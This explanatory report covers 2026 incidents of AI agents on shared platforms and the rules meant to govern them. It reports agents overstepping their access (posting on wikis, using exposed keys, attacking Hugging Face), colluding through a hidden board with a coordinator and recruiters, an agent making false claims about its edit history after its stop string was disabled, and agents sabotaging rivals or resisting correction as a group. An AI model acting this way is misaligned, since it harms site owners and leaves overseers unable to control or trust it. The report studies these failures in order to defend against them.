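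On 5 September, the day after the report, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed what it now called the "wiki incident", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In the full statement, which appears in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had treated misalignment (behaviour that goes against the intentions of a model's developers) mostly as a research question to discuss in publications, and that it was "past time" to set standards for sharing incidents.

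Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the statement left out when OpenAI learned of the activity and what it knew. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report from the company but would not say when. On 16 September OpenAI published the promised standards in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months.

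Meanwhile, volunteers were finding similar posts elsewhere by searching for text, user names and obscure questions that also appeared on DseWiki. Nolan (2026) describes several of these finds in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*.

| Site | What investigators found |
| --- | --- |
| A chemistry wiki set up by a high school teacher | Close to 30 edits between May and July, with links to help other agents |
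| Text-sharing sites | More than 100 messages about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa |
| A website of Vanderbilt University | Tens of thousands of requests for one news page |

Agents also collected access keys that people had left exposed online and used them to get crime figures from an FBI website. The researchers stressed that the figures were public and that the agents had not broken into a private database.

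By 9 September, one investigator had counted 18 further sites and Von Arx's group had counted 23. Everyone who spoke to Reuters agreed there were more than ten. The number depends on how much evidence each investigator required. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that most finds were a handful of posts, that many lacked independent confirmation, and that volunteers had not traced most of the sites to any company. Identical text posted in the same week is good evidence that the same agents were involved, but a similar question is much weaker evidence because another company's agents could have had a similar task.

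OpenAI said it was reviewing its agents' activity more broadly and had so far found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face incident. There could still be many cases like DseWiki, which was less severe than that incident.

The Wikimedia Foundation then searched its own sites and published the results on 5 October. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reports that the foundation found that agents it believes OpenAI ran had edited its wikis without the approval Wikipedia requires for bots. Almost all the edits were tests on pages that general readers do not see. Agents had also tried and failed to exploit a note-taking tool the foundation hosts, and their traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage of one service in May. The foundation found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems or data.

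Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, adds that some agents left notes about their tasks in the tool, but that the notes did not seem to lead to coordination. Apparently, agents do not always start cooperating when they have somewhere to write. A note helps only if another agent with the same task finds it, and DseWiki had enough agents for that to happen often.

### The message board of July 2026

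The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had a different message board, on an internal OpenAI system. Investigators believe they were a separate group, partly because the wiki agents had permission to read the web and the July agents did not. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had an impossible task and were looking for a way to cheat. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work from it, directly or through others. It also appointed recruiters. When agents had little time left, the recruiters pressed them to try experiments that would probably ruin their own chances but teach the group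 something. About 700 agents joined the attack, including over 90% of the 533 that were active on the board at its height. They recognised that it was outside their task and unethical, but reasoned that it would help the others. These figures do not show how easily an average agent gives in to its peers, because they cover only the agents that found the board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. Anderson points out that agents seldom found it unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that did may have been unusually easy to persuade.

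### The reverse of a bot conflict

The agents on DseWiki had no reason to revert one another, because the same page could serve them all and each new answer made it more useful to the rest. Mathbot and FrescoBot, by contrast, were in conflict because no version of a link could satisfy both. A search for bot-bot reverts would probably have missed nearly all of the activity on DseWiki, because a human moderator did the deleting.

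The harm also fell on different people than in a bot conflict, where at least one owner's work keeps disappearing and that owner has a reason to find the cause, as RussBot's owner did. When agents cooperate, their operator gets no such warning, because the agents seem to be doing better at their task. The person with a reason to complain was DseWiki's moderator, who noticed the posts within nine days. But the agents had no user page naming an operator to contact, which Wikipedia requires for bots. Outsiders took until late August to connect the posts with OpenAI.

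Changing one agent would have made almost no difference on DseWiki, because thousands of other posts would have remained and new agents kept arriving. A conflict between two bots, by contrast, can end when one program is changed. Only OpenAI could stop all the agents at once. The moderator could close the wiki to them, but they could move to another, and some did use several sites.

Anderson reports that OpenAI thinks the July incident happened partly because training agents to work under another agent's direction had made them more willing to defer to their peers. He warns that countering this by training agents to resist each other's influence could tie them too firmly to their own goals, making them harder for people to correct and more likely to fight, as agents did in Anthropic's three-language experiment.

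## Rules for agents on shared platforms, 2025 to 2026, and whether they work

Wikipedia's editors had more ways to deal with an unwanted agent than DseWiki's moderator did, and in March 2026 they used most of them on an account called TomWikiAssist. Their rules were written when bots were simple. Some worked just as well on an agent, but others worked only if the agent or its operator cooperated.

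### Agents that edit Wikipedia

TomWikiAssist began editing in the first week of March and created several articles, mainly about AI safety and long-term forecasting. The Wikipedian describes one as a competent summary that could pass a casual review. On 6 March, volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as machine-made. TomWikiAssist soon replied that it was an agent built with Anthropic's model Claude and OpenClaw, the program used in the *Agents of Chaos* study, and put a notice on its user page saying that an AI agent operated the account.

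The agent had no bot approval. According to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles*, it admitted this and said that continuing was a plausible interpretation of the rules. Wikipedia's bot policy hardly supports that reading, since it prohibits unapproved bots and lets any administrator block them summarily. An administrator blocked the account, citing the requirement for prior approval.

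The lack of bot approval therefore gave editors a reason to remove the agent, but the agent probably could not have obtained approval. A request has to state precisely what the bot will do. By the agent's own account, reported by Gizmodo, somebody told it to edit Wikipedia, and it then chose the articles and made the changes without a person's approval. The policy also bars unsupervised bots from context-dependent changes, such as correcting spelling, unless the operator can show that there will be no false positives or the community agrees to the risk. An unsupervised bot is therefore unlikely to get permission to write articles.

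The ban on language-model text that followed on 20 March restricted agents further. In AFP's *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*, Wikipedia's cofounder Jimmy Wales also ruled out direct editing by agents, but he thought they could usefully alert editors to niche news the editors would otherwise miss. Such an agent would not need editing rights, and a person would check each suggestion.

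Before the block, an editor had tried to stop the agent directly by posting a string of characters that triggers safety features in systems based on Claude. The agent stopped posting. Less than a week later, the administrator who had blocked it asked what its purpose had been. The agent answered at length on its own discussion page, which a blocked account can usually still edit. Another editor posted the string again, but it had no effect. An editor who searched the agent's public code found evidence that its operator had changed the code between the two attempts. Gizmodo reports only that the string failed, which fits the second attempt.

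The agent then accused the editors of harassment and asked any uninvolved editor to file a formal complaint for it, because the block kept it from filing one itself. After it also lost access to its discussion page, it kept posting on a blog and on Moltbook. The block worked throughout because the operator could not remove it by changing the agent's code.

The agent objected on its blog to questions about whether its owner had told it to edit Wikipedia, calling this "not a policy question". The bot policy does cover this question, because it makes the operator responsible for everything the account does. It also tells operators not to use the bot's account to answer messages about the bot. The agent also wrote that it had been editing for weeks before anyone flagged it, but the account was at most a few days old. Editors could check this claim against the public edit history.

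On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. It edited various articles through residential proxies, which make traffic seem to come from ordinary home connections, and it ignored warnings. It stopped when editors confronted it, and an administrator blocked it. Both accounts were easy to catch, so they show little about how many agents edit unnoticed. One editor bet that anyone in the discussion, which had drawn more than 140 comments, could build an agent to edit Wikipedia undetected.

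The Wikimedia Foundation complained that nobody had sought approval for edits by agents it attributed to OpenAI. Nearly all the edits were tests, and the English Wikipedia's policy allows a very small number of tests in practice areas without approval. The complaint is stronger for a few edits that, according to Bot Mutiny, changed the settings of a citation tool. The foundation believes the agents were trying to use the tool to fetch data from other websites, which no exception for testing would cover.

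### What each measure can stop

| Measure | Failure it can help with | Status for agents in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marked account | Message loops, hidden automation | In force on Wikipedia; under discussion at Libera.Chat |
| Named owner | Conflicts that people must settle | In force on Wikipedia |
| Permission for one task | Clashing tasks | In force on Wikipedia |
| Rate limit | Crowding | In force on Wikipedia |
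| Loop detection | Conflict loops | Wikipedia's three-revert rule, made for people and simple bots |
| Stop switch | Damage by one agent | Optional on Wikipedia |
| Public log | Slow conflicts, unplanned cooperation | In force on Wikipedia |
| Testing agents together | All of these | Some developers do it, but rarely |

The IRC network Libera.Chat was discussing several of these measures in the summer of 2026. Its rules forbid bots to join a channel without permission from the people who run it, yet people operating agents built with OpenClaw and similar software kept bringing them in. *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026) records that several of these operators had emailed Libera.Chat to say they believed the rules did not apply to their software. Participants in the meeting considered naming offending programs as examples but decided against it, because operators and agents tend to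 assume that anything missing from such a list is exempt. TomWikiAssist's "plausible interpretation" is a similar case. Someone has to enforce a written rule when people and programs interpret it in their own favour.

Libera.Chat also assumes that a language model may at any time take any action allowed by its harness, the software that connects it to its tools. If an agent's instructions confine it to one channel but its harness lets it join others, the network assumes it may join them, and staff may ban the software. This approach avoids having to predict the model's behaviour, but it also excludes agents that would have stayed in their channel, unless their operators remove the extra abilities.

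Efforts to mark bot messages have made less progress there. A feature called bot mode would tag every message from a bot so that other programs could recognise it and decline to answer. Members at the meeting leaned towards requiring it for bots that send language-model text, but could not agree on a rule for other bots. They thought a recommendation would be unenforceable, but did not want a requirement that staff rarely enforced. They postponed the decision to January 2027. The network had not yet deployed the feature, so it was untested there.

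The Wikimedia Foundation wants AI companies to mark their own agents. At a minimum, it said, site owners should be able to identify the companies' systems easily and choose how those systems interact with their services. An agent's name is easy to fake, but if a company signed its agents' requests with a secret key, a site could check the signature and apply its own rules. This would help with agents from companies that cooperate, but a site could not tell an unsigned agent from an ordinary visitor.

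Wikipedia requires bot accounts to be marked as automated and to name an owner whom people can contact. A bot that takes orders from other users must also verify who gave the order and disclose that user's name, usually in the edit summary. This rule would have helped the editor who complained in 2009 that nobody could find out who had told Cydebot to delete a category.

TomWikiAssist showed how the owner rule can fail. The agent named its supposed operator without being asked, and editors could not tell whether the name was right. Repeating it might also have broken Wikipedia's strict rule against revealing people's identities. Another problem is that more than one agent may use the same account. Anderson reports that during a British government test in 2026, copies of Claude Mythos 5 used accounts that other agents had created on GitHub, a site for sharing code. A platform that traced an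 edit to one of those accounts might have found the agent that created the account but not the one that made the edit.

Legal liability would give companies a reason to keep track of their agents even when platforms cannot. Greig reports that at a US Senate hearing shortly before 5 October, members of both parties raised the idea of making AI companies liable for damage their agents cause. It was only a suggestion at that point, and even if it became law, a court would need evidence of which company's agent caused the damage.

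### Limits, stop switches and logs

Rate limits do little against an agent like TomWikiAssist, which edited at a human pace. They are more useful against heavy automated traffic. The OpenAI traffic that may have contributed to Wikimedia's partial outage in May included millions of automated requests and hundreds of thousands of queries to the service that searches Wikidata.

The number of requests is a poor measure of the load, however. According to a Wikimedia slide presentation, people mostly read popular pages, and nearby servers keep copies of them. Bots also visit pages that hardly anyone reads, so more of their requests go to the main data centres. Bots account for 65% of the traffic that takes the most resources to serve. A limit based on the resources each request uses would therefore protect the site better than one that treats all requests alike.

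A limit on each account also fails when one owner has many accounts. At Wikipedia's norm of twenty edits a minute, 1,000 agents with separate accounts could make 20,000 edits a minute without any of them exceeding it. A shared limit for each owner would prevent this, but only if the platform knew which accounts had the same owner.

Agents also make loops harder to detect automatically, because they can restore the same claim in different words, which a search for repeated fingerprints would miss. Counting how often two accounts alternate edits on a page would still work, unless each agent used a new account for every edit.

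Wikipedia's policy suggests giving a bot a stop page, which it reads as it runs and which other editors can edit to switch it off. The operator has to program the bot to check the page and could later remove that check, much as TomWikiAssist's operator seems to have disabled the stop string. If the operator cooperates, a stop page is less disruptive than a block because it can switch off one faulty task and leave the others running.

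Public logs make it possible to find problems that no limit catches. The Wikimedia Foundation was able to publish a list of the edits it attributed to OpenAI's agents because its wikis had recorded every one. But searching logs on a large scale is expensive. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI put the cost of searching 50 petabytes of its own records for unintended agent activity at more than $500,000 a day, which few volunteer-run sites could afford for even one day.

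When one company controls the whole process, it can stop reviewing suggested edits without announcing it. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, August 2026) describes this happening at Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model Grok. Earlier in the year, Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) had reported that Grok was making most of the suggested edits as well as approving them.

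Approval by the same model is a weak check because the proposer and the reviewer can make the same mistake. If an independent reviewer misses one false edit in ten, 10 out of 100 get through. If the reviewer gets the same facts wrong as the proposer, all 100 may get through. For this reason, Anderson recommends always using a different model to monitor agents, ideally one from another model family.

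### Why well-behaved agents are not enough

All of these measures apply to one account or owner at a time, but many of the failures require at least two agents. Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors that can lead to any of three kinds of failure: miscoordination towards a shared goal, conflict between different goals, and collusion where agents should compete. Earlier cases illustrate all seven.

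| Risk factor | How it causes trouble | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information asymmetries | Agents know different things | Groups of four agents overlooked facts that only one of them had |
| Network effects | A small change spreads through connected systems | One duplicate park entered several databases |
| Selection pressures | Training or users' choices favour bad behaviour | OpenAI's agents learned to defer to other agents |
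| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to each other's reactions | Two booksellers' programs raised a price to $23 million |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot rely on promises | GPT-5.6 Sol undercut the minimum price it had proposed |
| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that its members lack | Agents on OpenAI's internal board organised recruiters and a coordinator |
| Multi-agent security | Connections between agents create new ways to attack | Ash sent Jarvis a link to instructions that an outsider could edit |

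The classification depends on what the agents' owners want, so it does not fit every case neatly. The agents on DseWiki were not competing with each other as sellers do. Anderson nevertheless counts similar cooperation among OpenAI's July agents as collusion, because OpenAI had meant them to work independently. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that some failures come from incompetence or security weaknesses and have little to do with goals. Those may need a different remedy from the platform, such as fixing a bug.

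Hammond and colleagues give several reasons why aligning each agent with its own user is not enough. One is that users may want incompatible things. In Anthropic's three-language experiment, an agent could serve its user perfectly only by defeating the agents that served the other two users, so more obedient agents would have made the conflict worse.

Errors that are tolerable in one agent can also build up across many. If 20 agents work in sequence and each gets its step right 99% of the time, all 20 steps are right only about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). This assumes that no agent corrects another's mistake. A reviewer near the end that carefully checked the earlier work instead of trusting it would improve the result.

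A group of agents can also do things that none of them would do alone. Anderson gives the example of hackers who used Claude for a spying campaign disclosed in November 2025. They divided the work into tasks that looked harmless, so each agent could do its part without recognising the campaign. This was deliberate misuse, but a monitor that reads each agent's record separately would also miss harmful work that agents divided up without anyone planning it. Anderson cites research by Makins and colleagues showing that such monitoring fails against divided tasks.

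Being able to stop each agent may not be enough to stop the group. Anderson cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that agents can resist correction as a group even if each one accepts it individually. Suppose two agents keep a service running, and each has instructions to restart the other within a minute if it stops. Both obey a stop command immediately, but if a person stops one, the other restarts it, so the person has to stop both within the same minute. With 1,000 such agents on different accounts, stopping them one at a time would not work.

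Similar agents do not always cooperate. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if they betray each other than if they cooperate. The agents could talk to each other, yet they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

### Testing agents together

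Developers can test for these failures before release, but few do so in any depth. In the safety documents Anderson reviewed, the only examples were some basic group tests for Claude Opus 5 and the competition between simulated vending-machine businesses. He points out that testing one agent might reveal the same bad behaviour but could not show how it would spread through a group.

Thorough testing takes a long time because there are so many possible groups of agents. Ten models can form 220 groups of three if a model can appear more than once in a group. Giving each group the 120 four-hour runs that Anthropic used in its three-language experiment would take 105,600 hours of running time, and testing different instructions or a fourth agent would add more. Developers can run tests in parallel, but they still have to choose which combinations matter most.

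Hammond and colleagues recommend testing models against a wide variety of other agents and studying how well simulations match real use. Anthropic's experiments show why both are needed. The agents in them were all Claude, and Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more because they will have different backgrounds and run on different models. Results from identical agents may therefore exaggerate correlated failures and truces.

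### Training or outside enforcement

There is good evidence that training can change how agents treat each other. In the vending-machine competition, Claude lied to others, formed cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic attributed this to training for business tasks and to training that made the model resist hostile agents. According to Anderson, the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8.

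The improvement did not carry over to every setting. Opus 4.8 agents still sabotaged each other in the three-language experiment, and one repeatedly shut down its rivals' work with a program it had disguised as a system health monitor. Removing one cause of bad behaviour in a market does not necessarily teach a model how to handle a shared computer.

OpenAI partly blames one kind of training for its agents' deference to one another, but Anderson also argues that other kinds can cause their own problems. If developers reward agents for their individual shares of a result, each agent has a reason to exaggerate its contribution or hide its methods so that others cannot claim credit. Competition can teach agents to exploit each other. Adding a model to grade their conduct does not necessarily help, because agents that get more reward by misbehaving have a reason to hide it from the grader.

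More encouragingly, a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which Anderson cites, found that the spread of harmful ideas between agents is easy to mitigate for now. Anderson suspects this is partly because the ideas that would really spread are hard to simulate, so the study may have tested ideas that were unusually easy to stop.

The argument for outside enforcement is that a platform cannot inspect or retrain the agents that visit it. Libera.Chat's staff do not need to know whether a model has learned to respect channel rules if its software cannot join other channels. Knowing a rule also does not reliably stop an agent from breaking it, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face showed. Anthropic concludes that its models understood in the abstract that sources have motives and that a majority can be wrong, but did not reliably act on this unless prompted.

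But a platform can enforce rules only on what it controls. OpenAI's read-only rule did not keep its agents from posting on DseWiki. Access rules also cannot make an agent mention the one fact that would change a group's decision, or ask its user before winning a dispute over a programming language, because those choices depend on the model.

Anthropic therefore recommends work on both the agents and their surroundings. It points out that markets, courts and peer review give people reasons to be honest and ways to correct mistakes, even though they don't make people better judges of the truth. Agents have no equivalent yet. They enter a market with no reputation to lose, and nobody remembers how they behaved last time.

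This is still a proposal, and reputation in particular would depend on first being able to identify agents. An agent that can pick a new name whenever it posts, as those on DseWiki could, loses nothing when one name gets a bad reputation.
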